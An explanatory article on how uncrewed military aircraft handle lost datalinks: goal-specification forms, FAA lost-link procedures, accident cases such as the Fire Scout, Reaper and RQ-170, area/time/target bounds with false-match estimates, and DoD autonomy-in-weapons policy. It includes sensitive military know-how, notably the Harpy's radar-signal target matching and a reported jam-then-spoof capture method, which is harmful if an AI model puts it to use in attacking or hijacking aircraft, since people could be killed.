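# Collaborative autonomy for uncrewed aircraft when communications fail

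## How uncrewed aircraft are tasked and what a lost link changes

An uncrewed aircraft has no one on board and is flown by a remote operator, by onboard software or by both. Armed forces use such aircraft for reconnaissance and strikes, and the larger ones have long depended on a radio connection to people on the ground. In the mid-2010s most American ones needed constant control by a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator, supported by a large number of analysts, according to *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015), a notice from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). An opponent can break that arrangement by jamming the radio. Since then DARPA and the US Air Force have funded work on collaborative autonomy, which is software that lets several aircraft share information, divide tasks and coordinate under one supervisor, and that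 should keep a mission going when the supervisor is out of reach.

A lost link causes difficulty even with a single aircraft. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft has orders to photograph a bridge, a rail yard, an airstrip and a river crossing, then fly home. After it has photographed the bridge and the rail yard, its operator loses contact. A few minutes later it detects an unmapped radar near the airstrip. A headwind has also used so much fuel that the aircraft can reach the airstrip or the river crossing but not both. If the link were working, the operator could quickly help decide what the aircraft should do next.

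### What the link carries

The datalink is the radio connection that carries commands to an aircraft and data back from it. Communications are degraded when links still work but are slow, intermittent or short-ranged, and denied when nothing gets through. A lost link refers more narrowly to the loss of the command connection between an operator and an aircraft. Nobody can then change the aircraft's orders or receive its pictures, so the photographs of the bridge and the rail yard exist only on board until the aircraft lands or the link comes back.

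An aircraft that loses its link keeps flying because flight control, the software that keeps it stable and on its heading, runs on board and needs no one on the ground. The lost link causes problems for mission autonomy, the software that chooses tactics and carries out tasks. Engineers increasingly build the two as separate pieces. ExecutiveGov reported that the Air Force's reference designs for autonomy split mission software from safety-critical flight systems so that the service can update the mission software without affecting the airworthiness of the flight systems. On the Air Force's new uncrewed fighters, specialist firms write the mission autonomy and the aircraft's manufacturer joins it to the flight software, according to Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

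In supervisory control, which falls between constant remote piloting and full independence, a person sets goals and approves or changes plans while software does the flying and the detailed planning. The program page for DARPA's *CODE*, an effort to add such software to existing aircraft, describes aircraft that continually assess their own state and surroundings and recommend joint actions to a mission supervisor, who approves or disapproves them. When the link is lost, the supervisor can no longer approve changes. The software then either keeps to the last approved plan or makes only those changes that someone decided before take-off would need no approval. The simplest such arrangement is a contingency plan, a set of actions loaded before flight that the aircraft takes on its own after losing the link, such as turning for home.

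### Five ways to state a goal

How much the aircraft can do about the radar and the headwind depends on how its goal was stated. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes tasking as delegation from a supervisor to a subordinate. The supervisor can specify a goal to reach, a plan to follow, things to avoid, things to include, or a "policy", meaning a formula for how good different outcomes are. For a goal, plan or constraint, the subordinate must comply if possible and otherwise report, which an aircraft without a link cannot do. Only a policy carries no duty to report, because the subordinate just works for the best value it can get. To remain usable after a lost link, the tasking must therefore specify in advance what happens when the plan fails. The five forms that follow run roughly from least freedom to most, and real systems mix them.

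A fixed route lists points, heights and speeds, and marks where the camera runs. Out of contact, the software can still correct for wind, hold altitude and work the camera, but it cannot decide whether to go to the next point. The reconnaissance aircraft flies past the new radar because the route goes past it, and it runs short of fuel on the way home unless a separate low-fuel rule cuts the trip short. Miller describes the duty under a plan as following it "regardless of outcome". The advantage of a fixed route is that people on the ground know roughly where the aircraft is even when they cannot see it.

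A task list might tell an aircraft to photograph the bridge, the rail yard, the airstrip and the river crossing and land by 16:00, leaving the path to the software. *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments* describes a related approach, task-based guidance, in which the pilot of a crewed aircraft assigns high-level tasks to software aboard uncrewed ones. With a task list, the aircraft can fly around the radar and, if the order is free, visit the river crossing first. But the list doesn't specify which places matter more, so the aircraft has no basis for giving up one to reach another. The software then needs a tie-breaker, perhaps the listed order or the nearest place first, and the result may be a choice the commander never considered.

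A play is a named, reusable tactic with settings that a commander fills in and a team of aircraft then carries out. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) applied this idea from team sports to uncrewed aircraft, under a DARPA program that aimed to have one person control five or more of them in simulation. According to the paper, each uncrewed aircraft flying over Afghanistan at the time needed four or five controllers. A quarterback can run a team while busy himself because everyone already knows the play. Miller and colleagues add that human supervisors have long relied on subordinates in this way when out of communication range.

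A play is an entry in a task model that the human and the software share. The model breaks each task into subtasks, some required, some optional and some alternatives to one another, until it reaches actions that the control software can execute. In one of Miller's prototypes, a commander who called "Airfield Denial" had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and a planner could then fill in the rest. As few as five selections could produce a viable plan for several aircraft. In the design by Miller, Funk and colleagues, another component makes moment-by-moment adjustments during flight.

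For the reconnaissance mission, the play might be "survey under threat", with the four places, a landing time and a minimum distance from any radar as its settings. One branch could have the aircraft stand off and photograph the airstrip at an angle if a radar appears during the flight. Another could have it keep whichever place is nearer home if fuel runs short. These branches let the aircraft change its tactic as well as its path, but it has no instructions for situations they don't cover. If the enemy has moved the river crossing five kilometers upstream and left a decoy, and no branch covers decoys, the aircraft photographs the decoy and returns.

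Most of the evidence in favor of plays concerns the operator. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022) describes IMPACT, in which an operator calls a play for air surveillance of a building and software recommends a vehicle based on estimated time en route and fuel use. Miller conceded that the early prototypes had not been rigorously tested with human users. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, then ran three experiments in which participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, manual waypoint control or both. As the title indicates, the flexible interface improved performance. Because the participants were present to supervise, the result bears on workload but does not show how well a play works without a supervisor.

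A score function is a formula for the value of an aircraft doing a task, and it defines what the team tries to maximize. Miller's policy is one example. He and his colleagues built a version to allocate battlefield radio bandwidth. A commander might value any request for weather information at 0.2, but at 0.8 if it came from the zone reconnaissance task, over a particular satellite, to a particular division. Software then allocated bandwidth according to these values.

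Suppose the commander of the reconnaissance mission puts the pictures of the bridge and the rail yard at 4 points each, the river crossing at 6, the airstrip at 15 and the loss of the aircraft at minus 20. Let p be the chance of getting home. With the link down, one more stop worth v points has an expected score of

p × (8 + v) − (1 − p) × 20

because the 8 points already on board come home only if the aircraft does. Say the new radar leaves a 75% chance of returning from the airstrip, against 98% from the river crossing. The airstrip then scores 0.75 × 23 − 0.25 × 20 = 12.25, and the river crossing 0.98 × 14 − 0.02 × 20 = 13.32. The aircraft goes to the river crossing. With a working link the operator would already hold the first two pictures, those 8 points would be safe, and the airstrip would come out ahead by 14.25 to 13.48.

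So the software can weigh one place against another and drop the one that scores lower, which a task list does not allow. It cannot check the numbers it is given, so if the 15 was a guess from last week, the aircraft acts on that guess. The form of the score function matters as much as the weights. A function written for a connected aircraft, which counts pictures as soon as the camera takes them, would have sent the disconnected aircraft past the radar. Miller thinks more specific instructions will generally, though not always, get a commander closer to the result he wants. He would keep abstract policy for unexpected and unfamiliar situations, which a lost link can easily produce.

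An objective with bounds goes further and doesn't name the four places. Bounds are limits on area, time and type of target within which an aircraft may act without asking. The order might be to find out whether the enemy can move armor across the river tonight, while staying inside a set area, taking only pictures and landing by 16:00. The software may then skip the airstrip and follow the river upstream to find a crossing that nobody had listed. It may not leave the area or stay late, even to follow a promising lead. It also has no way to receive word that the objective has lapsed, so if a ceasefire begins an hour after the link fails, it will keep searching until it has to land.

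In this last form, the software still needs a score function to measure progress toward the objective when it chooses between upstream and downstream. A developer has written that function and the commander may never have seen it, so some of the choices that appear to be the aircraft's were made by the developer.

### Commander's intent

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. Subordinates use it to choose their own actions when their orders no longer fit the situation.

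Armies and air forces developed command by intent for people, partly because communications could fail, which is also why it is now being applied to uncrewed aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that the US Air Force expected jamming and other disruption of its communications when it rewrote its basic doctrine around intent. In the Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023), commanders direct "what" and "why" and subordinates devise "how". The US Army's 1993 field manual, quoted by the Center for Army Lessons Learned, required that the intent be clear two levels below the commander issuing it and that it still apply when the plan no longer does.

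In an extreme example from the same U.S. Air Force publication, Lieutenant Colonel Marshall Webb and the crews of seven helicopters flew rescue support for a week after the attacks of September 11, 2001, on the words "go help Americans". That was enough because the crews could work out for themselves what would count as help, whom to ask and which risks were worth taking. Under the doctrine, greater competence and trust permit a more concise intent. A pilot in the reconnaissance aircraft who knew that the photographs were meant to show armor crossing the river would skip the airstrip without hesitation. Software can act on a mission's purpose only to the extent that someone encoded it as a branch, a weight or a bound before take-off. Even with human subordinates, the Air Force warns that distributing control in contested environments raises the risk of unintended consequences when they lack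 an accurate picture of the wider mission.

### Testing aircraft that are out of contact

Testing any of this in the air is expensive, and *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* counts swarming drones among the things that traditional test ranges were never designed for. Testers get around part of the problem with live/virtual/constructive tests, which combine real and simulated elements. Sandia National Laboratories' *LVC (Live-Virtual Constructive)* defines live as real people with real equipment, virtual as real people with simulated equipment, and constructive as simulated people with simulated equipment. In a test of the reconnaissance mission, the aircraft over the range would be live, a second aircraft flown by someone at a simulator would be virtual, and the surprise radar would be constructive, a message that the test team injects into the aircraft's software. The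 team can also script the lost link by withholding the operator's messages while a safety pilot keeps a separate connection.

The live aircraft is often a surrogate, flown in place of the aircraft the software is meant for because it is available. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) suggests testing first in simulated physics, then on a small, cheap uncrewed aircraft such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, and finally on the operational aircraft. Even a foam hobby aircraft can supply the software with its position and speed. The guidebook also cautions that a surrogate may differ too much from the final aircraft for its results to carry over. A foam aircraft can show that the software picks the river crossing when the formula favors it, but not how far away a jet would detect the radar or how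 much fuel the detour would use.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Rules set out what an aircraft may do and who must approve it, but not what it did. Accident records show what happened to real hardware in real weather, though they omit most of the flights on which a lost link caused no harm. According to the Department of Defense, formal verification can prove that a design behaves as intended under all the circumstances its specification defines, but it may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. A proof that two aircraft will agree on who photographs the airstrip is therefore only as reliable as its model of the radio. Simulations depend on their models in the same way, but they can repeat the lost link ten thousand times and find the assumption that determines the outcome. Wargames put people on both sides and reveal tactics that no programmer had included,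 but they usually assume that the software works, so they are weak evidence that it does. Flight tests show that the software worked on one aircraft, on one day, under conditions the test team chose. They reveal little about rare failures, and the Department of Defense accepts that complete testing before fielding is often impossible and that many of the gravest failures are very rare. Public displays show that the aircraft can fly together at least once in a setting the owner picked, but they seldom reveal how much of the flying somebody planned in advance. Only wartime use involves an enemy who is really trying to break the link, but it is the hardest evidence to check because both sides have reasons to exaggerate their successes and hide how their aircraft work.

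## Lost-link procedures in regulations and accident records

There is a long public record of contingency plans, the simplest arrangement for flying without an operator. Civil aviation authorities publish lost-link procedures for uncrewed aircraft because these aircraft share airspace with airliners. Military investigators publish reports on some aircraft that did not behave as they should have after losing the link.

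The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described the full lost-link procedure in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operational Approval* (2013), a notice to its inspectors on judging applications to fly uncrewed aircraft outside restricted military airspace. The notice expired in 2014. A committee of government and industry members working for the FAA later set out the timing in more detail in the *Final ARC Recommendations Report* (2019).

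### From the last message to the landing

The FAA's *N JO 7110.724 5-2-9 UAS Lost Link* (2016) treats the failure of either the uplink to the aircraft or the downlink from it as a lost link. The aircraft usually has to infer the failure from a lack of messages. The committee assumed that an onboard timer counts down from the last successful message and restarts whenever another arrives. If the timer runs out, the aircraft begins its contingency plan.

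Weather and severe turbulence can interrupt a link briefly, so with a short countdown the aircraft would abandon its mission over an interruption that was about to clear. A long countdown leaves the aircraft flying while nobody can control it. At 300 kilometers an hour, an aircraft covers 10 kilometers in two minutes, which is harmless over open ocean but could take it across an airport's approach path. The committee therefore wanted a separate countdown for each phase of flight, which the operator and air traffic control would agree in advance. It expected that countdown to be much longer at cruising height than near an airport, and it left the figures to further research.

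When the lost-link timer runs out, the aircraft can change its transponder code, the four-digit number it broadcasts to air traffic radar. Code 7400 has meant a lost link in US airspace since November 10, 2016. *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020), a paper from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, describes the alert that the code triggers on controllers' screens. Some aircraft could not broadcast 7400 when the FAA introduced it, so they kept using 7600, the code for a failed radio.

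The aircraft's next move depends on whether its plan gives priority to reconnecting or to avoiding other traffic. Climbing can help restore a direct link to a ground antenna, because the curve of the Earth blocks such a link beyond roughly 130 kilometers for an aircraft at 1,000 meters and 260 kilometers at 4,000 meters. It does little for a satellite link, and it takes the aircraft through altitudes that controllers may have assigned to other traffic. The FAA's 2013 notice gave priority to avoiding other traffic. Unless the FAA had authorized something else, the aircraft had to keep to its last clearance long enough for controllers to move other aircraft aside, and its plan had to avoid unexpected reversals and altitude changes.

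After that, the aircraft follows a route that its operator loaded before take-off and that the FAA and local controllers had agreed on. Under the notice, the route generally ran over water or thinly populated land to an orbit point within sight of a place where the link might come back. Orbit points could not lie on airways or in published holding areas. If the aircraft lost its link inside a restricted area, or in the controlled airspace above 18,000 feet, it normally had to stay there until someone restored contact.

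The plan must also cover how the flight ends if the link never returns. Some aircraft can land themselves. Others can fly to another orbit point and try to regain the link there, which may work if terrain blocked the signal at the first point. Failing that, the aircraft flies to a flight termination point, a place planners chose for deliberately ending the flight, and may circle there until the link returns or the fuel runs out. An aircraft that cannot land itself must reach this point before it runs out of fuel, and the choice of point mostly determines where it will crash.

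### Why controllers need to know the route

A pilot who loses radio contact can still see and steer around other aircraft, but an uncrewed aircraft that loses its link has nobody aboard to do this, and controllers cannot tell it to turn. They have to move other aircraft out of its way, which they can do only if they know where it will go. The committee called predictability "a fundamental requirement" for air traffic control when something goes wrong.

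The FAA's standing order to controllers covers lost links in *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*. A controller who sees code 7400 looks up the lost-link procedure in the aircraft's flight authorization and coordinates with others so that the aircraft can fly it. When feasible, the controller also tells a supervisor, who can document the event. If the aircraft departs from its programmed procedure, the controller follows the order's chapter on emergencies. This was the text in March 2026, and a further change took effect on July 9 (FAA, 2026).

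Looking up the lost-link procedure takes time, and procedures vary. *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a George Mason University student project for the research organization MITRE, reported that manufacturers and operators each had their own, which made flights harder to predict. Seven years later, the committee was still asking the FAA for standard procedures and suggested that, in the meantime, every flight plan include the ground station's telephone number. RTCA, a US standards body, has since published guidance, but the FAA must formally consider it before it becomes official, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS in case command and control link*. Britain has also adopted code 7400, but Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* reported that the International Civil Aviation Organization had not yet recognized it.

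Most lost-link procedures are written for aircraft that lose their links one at a time. Between 2012 and 2015 the Department of Defense and the FAA tested holding points near airports that only uncrewed aircraft in trouble would use. Controllers found the points useful and fairly easy to manage, but only a few aircraft took part. Later walkthroughs at an FAA research center identified possible problems when several aircraft had to hold near the same airport. A jammer could force a whole group to hold there at once.

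The 2013 notice also barred from shared airspace any uncrewed aircraft whose pilot could not intervene directly, but oddly exempted aircraft that had lost their link. The reason was that the pilot is arguably already unable to intervene at that point. The FAA could presumably accept this because such an aircraft has no decisions left to make. The same argument would not cover software that chose a new route in response to what it detected in flight.

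These rules govern civil airspace and don't apply in war zones, but military practice starts from similar reasoning. *System Considerations*, a section of a US Navy training manual, requires every uncrewed aircraft to have a means of automatic recovery so that operations stay predictable when the link fails.

### The Fire Scout that flew toward Washington

On August 2, 2010, Navy operators at Patuxent River, Maryland, lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight, FlightGlobal reported. In AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, Navy spokesman Commander Danny Hernandez said that an onboard program should have brought the helicopter straight back to the airfield to land. Instead, it flew 23 miles north-northwest into the restricted airspace around the capital.

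The operators regained control of a runaway Navy Fire Scout helicopter by switching to another ground control station, according to a Navy captain's statement in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). Reports of how long it flew without control range from 20 minutes, in Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010), to about 30, in IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters Nearly Sent to Intercept Runaway Drone That Veered Off Course*. Defense Update put the helicopter about 40 miles from Washington when it turned back. Flying magazine reported no conflicts with crewed aircraft, and the Navy grounded the whole Fire Scout fleet while it investigated.

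The Navy blamed a software error, and The Register also reported a user's mistake. Reports differ on whether the software broke the link or only stopped the aircraft from returning, but either way the plan was sound. The aircraft's software has to start the plan, so a software fault can remove the fallback when operators need it.

### The Reaper that Americans shot down

On September 13, 2009, the crew of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed aircraft, lost control of it during a combat mission over Afghanistan. It was on course to leave the country, so the Air Force had a crewed aircraft bring it down in a remote part of the north, where it hit a mountainside. U.S. Air Forces Central's statement that day, *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), reported no civilian injuries. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2010), which cited a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents, controllers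 tried repeatedly to regain control as the aircraft flew toward Tajikistan. As a last resort, commanders sent an F-15E fighter, which shot it down with a missile.

The Air Force did not disclose the Reaper's contingency plan in its statement. The aircraft "remained on a course" out of the country, which suggests it was holding its last heading. The plan may never have started, or the operators may have loaded one that would have turned the aircraft too late. Holding the last clearance is sensible in crowded civil airspace because it gives controllers time to respond, but if the radio link fails near a border, it can cause a diplomatic incident.

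### The RQ-170 and its competing explanations

The 2011 RQ-170 Sentinel incident is the most important case for aircraft facing a capable enemy, but also the hardest to establish. US operators lost contact with the stealthy reconnaissance aircraft on November 29, according to Government Executive's *Officials* (2011). Days later, Iranian television showed what looked like the same aircraft, apparently almost undamaged. Dawn (2011) reported that operators had programmed the RQ-170 to return to base on its own if its datalink failed.

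US military officials said that the RQ-170 Sentinel malfunctioned over western Afghanistan and glided into Iran, according to Good Morning America. Officials who spoke to Government Executive suspected the navigation system. The defense analyst Loren Thompson argued in The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran* that, since the automatic return had not worked, some software or mechanical part had probably failed.

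Iran's account changed within the first day. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011) noted initial reports that Iranian forces had shot the aircraft down, then a claim that an electronic warfare unit had taken control of it. An Iranian engineer later gave a more detailed version in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, and the security specialist Bruce Schneier quoted the key passage in *More on the Captured U.S. Drone* (2011). The engineer said the Iranians first jammed the link, which forced the aircraft onto autopilot, then sent false satellite-navigation signals (spoofing) so that it would "land on its own where we wanted it to".

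If the engineer was right, Thompson's clue proves little, because an aircraft with a wrong position estimate could carry out its return plan correctly and land in the wrong country. To its operators, that would look the same as if the plan had never started.

There are good reasons to doubt the engineer's account. American specialists in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* questioned whether Iran had the skill for such an operation. It would also be much harder to mislead an aircraft that steers mainly by inertial navigation, which tracks its own motion without outside signals. SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn’t Down Captured Drone* reported that General Norton Schwartz, then the Air Force chief of staff, told Reuters that the service knew the cause and that Iran had nothing to do with it. He would not release the details. However, the Washington Free Beacon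 described one unnamed US official as pointing to American reports of spoofing.

A malfunction is the better-supported explanation because it comes from Schwartz, a named officer with access to the evidence, while the hijacking account comes from anonymous sources. But Schwartz also had a reason to deny that Iran could capture American aircraft by radio, and nobody outside the government can check his claim. The hijacking account still deserves planners' attention because it describes an attack on the contingency plan itself, in which jamming makes the aircraft start a behavior that the enemy already knows.

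### Predators that did not come home

Four Air Force investigations of the MQ-1 Predator, an older and smaller relative of the Reaper, left similar gaps. On April 20, 2009, a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact with its ground station and did not return to base. Searchers recovered the wreck, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). Another Predator lost its downlink on May 13, 2009, and also failed to return. Investigators presumed it had crashed but never found the site, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009).

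A third Predator crashed on September 18, 2012, shortly after its crew lost the satellite link. The pilot ran the proper checklist without success. Investigators thought a catastrophic loss of power might have come first but could not establish its cause, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2013). Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019) describes the fourth loss, in which the aircraft disappeared on September 4, 2017, about 16 hours into a mission in the Middle East and Central Asia region. The U.S. Air Force investigator concluded the cause was a lost link and a failure to restore it "for unknown reasons". Nobody had found the wreck when the investigation ended.

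The 2012 crash suggests one reason why an aircraft may never fly its loaded route. A power failure can disable the radio and the flight computer together. The ground crew sees what looks like a lost link, but no contingency plan could have helped. Investigators then struggle to tell a power failure from a lost link, because the failed downlink was also their main source of data from the aircraft. If the wreck is missing, they have almost no evidence.

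### The recoveries that nobody reports

All of these cases became public because something went badly wrong. An aircraft that loses its link, flies its route and reconnects ten minutes later leaves no wreck and no reason to investigate. The FAA's reporting rules in 2013 also tended to keep such events out of the record. Civil operators, and some public ones, had to report fly-aways to the FAA within 24 hours, but the FAA treated these as separate from lost links. Operators also sent monthly reports of unusual equipment malfunctions, but the FAA's examples of what to include expressly excluded loss of the control link.

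The FAA (2026) revised its mandatory reporting rule for controllers in June, but the new version leaves a similar gap. Its paragraph on uncrewed aircraft covers unsafe, hazardous or suspicious activity, which does not include a lost link that goes to plan. Controllers may still document such events through their supervisors, but these internal notes do not provide a public count.

The accident reports are good evidence of how contingency plans can fail, but without a count of all lost links they cannot show how often. The four Predator failures, for example, would mean that the plan worked 99.9% of the time if the fleet had lost its links 4,000 times over those years, but only half the time if it had lost them eight times. The investigators' findings are consistent with both.

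### A plan fixed before take-off

Even a lost-link plan that works every time has the same weakness as any fixed route, because planners write it before the flight. They can add rules for low fuel, or a boundary that would have turned the Reaper around, but each one covers only a problem that somebody anticipated.

This rigidity is useful to civil controllers, who clear airspace assuming the aircraft will follow its filed procedure, but an enemy can also exploit it. If the plan is to return home, jamming alone is enough to end the mission, and a gun crew that has watched a few returns knows where to wait. This matters more in current wars, where jamming happens daily, than where a lost link is a rare accident. DARPA's CODE program set out to replace the fixed fallback. Before CODE, according to DARPA (2019), an aircraft that lost communications went back to its last programmed mission. CODE's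 aircraft were meant to share information and adapt together.

An aircraft that could find its own way around a new radar would be more likely to get home, but the controllers and friendly air defense crews along the way would no longer know where to expect it, a drawback evident from the FAA's rules.

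## Rules that bound autonomy by area, time and type of target

When an aircraft chooses its own route, its commander cannot give controllers or friendly air defense crews that route in advance, but can tell them the area it will stay within, the time by which it will have left, and what it may attack. The aircraft in DARPA's CODE program carried such limits as mission rules loaded before take-off. The limits matter most when an aircraft is armed, because a mistake about what lies below can then kill people. Each limit depends on something the software has to measure or estimate in flight, and each leaves a different uncertainty.

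### Area

A planner sets the area by loading the corners of a polygon, usually with a floor and a ceiling. In flight, the software keeps comparing the aircraft's position with the edges and turns the aircraft back before it crosses one. An armed mission needs one boundary for the aircraft and another for the places it may hit, because an aircraft can stay inside its own boundary and release a missile that lands 20 kilometers outside it.

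The software works from an estimate of the aircraft's position, which gets worse when an enemy jams satellite navigation. A good inertial system drifts by very roughly one nautical mile (1.85 kilometers) an hour, so after two hours without correction the error could be 3.7 kilometers. To be confident that the aircraft stayed inside a box 10 kilometers on a side, the planner would have to move every edge in by that much. This would leave a square 2.6 kilometers across, with an area of less than 7 of the original 100 square kilometers. Matching the ground against stored images can correct the drift, but not over open sea or through thick cloud.

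Even with perfect navigation, the boundary controls only the aircraft and its weapons. Anyone else can enter the box.

### Time

The planner sets a start time, an expiry time and what the aircraft does at expiry, such as flying home, making the weapon safe or destroying it. The clock can run from launch or from the last contact with the operator. The second option makes more sense for an aircraft that may lose its link, because the commander's information stops reaching it at that point. Time limits are the easiest to enforce because onboard clocks barely drift over a few hours.

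The commander may not know how much has changed since the last good picture of the area. If a reconnaissance satellite spots a mobile missile launcher that can drive at 40 kilometers an hour, half an hour later the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometers, an area of about 1,260 square kilometers if roads and terrain don't get in the way. After an hour the area is four times as large. A commander with old information therefore has a reason to set a larger area, which loosens the area limit to make up for the age of the data behind another limit.

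### Type of target

To limit the type of target, the planner has to describe it in terms a sensor can measure. For a camera, the description consists of a trained image classifier and a minimum score for accepting a match. For a radio receiver, it can be much simpler. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, which has been in service for more than three decades.

Harpy is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead in its body. Israel Aerospace Industries developed it in the 1980s, and Israel sold it abroad, including to China. A crew launches it from a truck, often without knowing of any particular radar. It flies to an assigned area and circles there while its receiver compares incoming radar signals with a library that the crew loaded before launch. Useful features for matching include frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses. When a signal matches, Harpy dives on the source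 and explodes. If the radar shuts down during the dive, Harpy can climb away and resume searching.

Missile-battery radars are close to the best case for limiting targets by type, because few civilians own anything that transmits like them. But the signal identifies only the kind of transmitter, not who is operating it or what is nearby. Russia and Ukraine both entered their war with Soviet-designed S-300 batteries, so it would be hard to tell one side's radars from the other's by matching signals to a library. A crew can also park its radar beside an apartment building without changing the signal.

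Image classifiers have the same problem, and the features they rely on are less distinctive. A truck carrying pipes can look like a rocket launcher from above, and whether it counts as a match depends on a threshold the developers chose.

### How the bounds combine

Commanders often treat the three bounds as separate safeguards, but they act together on the number of mistakes to expect. For a single search,

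expected false matches = area searched × lookalikes per square kilometer × false-match rate

where a lookalike is an object that the software might confuse with the target, and the false-match rate is the share of lookalikes that it wrongly accepts.

In a hypothetical example, an aircraft searches 400 square kilometers for an hour. It examines 20 lookalikes, or 0.05 per square kilometer, and has a 2% chance of mistaking each one for a target. It should produce 0.4 false matches on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 33%. Halving the area halves the expected number to 0.2.

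The formula has no term for time because it treats the lookalikes as a fixed set, but in practice new ones drive in or switch on. If the aircraft stays for two hours instead of one and six more arrive during the second hour, the software examines 16 in all and the expected number rises to 0.32. That removes more than half of the gain from the smaller area, and ten arrivals would remove all of it.

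| Search | Examinations | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km², one hour | 20 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 200 km², one hour | 10 | 0.20 | 18% |
| 200 km², two hours, six new lookalikes | 16 | 0.32 | 28% |
| The same, with the first ten examined again | 26 | 0.52 | 41% |

The last row assumes that the software judges the original ten objects again in the second hour, with a new 2% chance of error on each. That is realistic if errors come from changing light, angle or interference, but pessimistic if they come from an object's shape, since an object judged correctly once will probably be judged correctly again. Testers can find out which applies only by running the software repeatedly on the same objects.

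Averages also don't show where the lookalikes are. If 15 of the 20 stand in a town that covers a quarter of the area, excluding the town alone lowers the expected number to 0.1, half the number left after giving up 200 square kilometers at random. An enemy can raise the number with cheap decoys. Each cut also removes places where the launcher might be, so a commander who wants it found will always feel some pressure to widen the box.

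### What the Pentagon requires

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. The 2012 version required testing, training and doctrine to ensure that a weapon completed its engagements "in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions" or, if it could not, stopped or sought more input from a person. This requirement did not mention area.

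The replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), added geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" to the sentence. It also requires the measures to provide "sufficient confidence" in the result, where the 2012 text required them to "ensure" it. Neither version sets a maximum duration or area. The standard is what the commander and operator intend, so a commander who intends to search a whole province for twelve hours can satisfy it.

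The 2023 text addresses target type in its rules for reviewing weapons. Officials who review a new autonomous weapon must check that its target selection logic and planned use account for risks to non-targets. An approved weapon must be reviewed again if its intended targets change substantially.

Whether a weapon needs that review depends on how a person chose the target. The department calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not, so limiting a weapon to a type of target doesn't make it semi-autonomous. If the US military developed a weapon like Harpy to hunt for any radar of a given type, three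 senior officials would have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is blurred because it depends partly on area and time. The definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes homing missiles that find their target after launch, provided that tactics maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine. A radar-hunting missile that flies for two minutes toward a known battery could qualify, but one with the same seeker that circles for hours probably would not.

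### The clause on lost communications

The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. An aircraft that lost contact could still finish an attack that a person had ordered.

The 2023 text no longer contains that clause. It mentions degraded communications only in the definition of failure, as one possible cause alongside jamming, spoofing and software errors.

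The deletion has a limited effect on semi-autonomous weapons, which are still defined as weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. They are exempt from senior review only if they have no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". If a developer added a mode for choosing targets after a lost link, the weapon would become autonomous and need the review. The 2012 clause never covered autonomous weapons. Once senior officials had approved one, it could keep selecting targets without a link under either version, within the limits of the approval.

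Still, the deleted clause had required designers to build in a particular behavior for a lost link, and a tester could check that behavior by cutting the link. The current definitions depend on what a weapon is "intended" to do. If a faulty seeker locks onto the wrong vehicle after the link drops, that is now a failure like any other, and developers have to reduce the chance of it to an acceptable level. The 2023 definition adds that this does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

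The general rule on timeframe and area now determines what a disconnected weapon must do. If the weapon cannot complete the engagement within those limits, it must terminate the engagement or get more operator input, and without a link it can only terminate. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver provision does not cover this rule.

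Opinions differed on how much the revision changed. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for it, called it "not a major policy change" and said it prohibited no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The introduction to the commentary by Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, called the revision the first major policy update since then. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not changed radically, but criticized this because it considered the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

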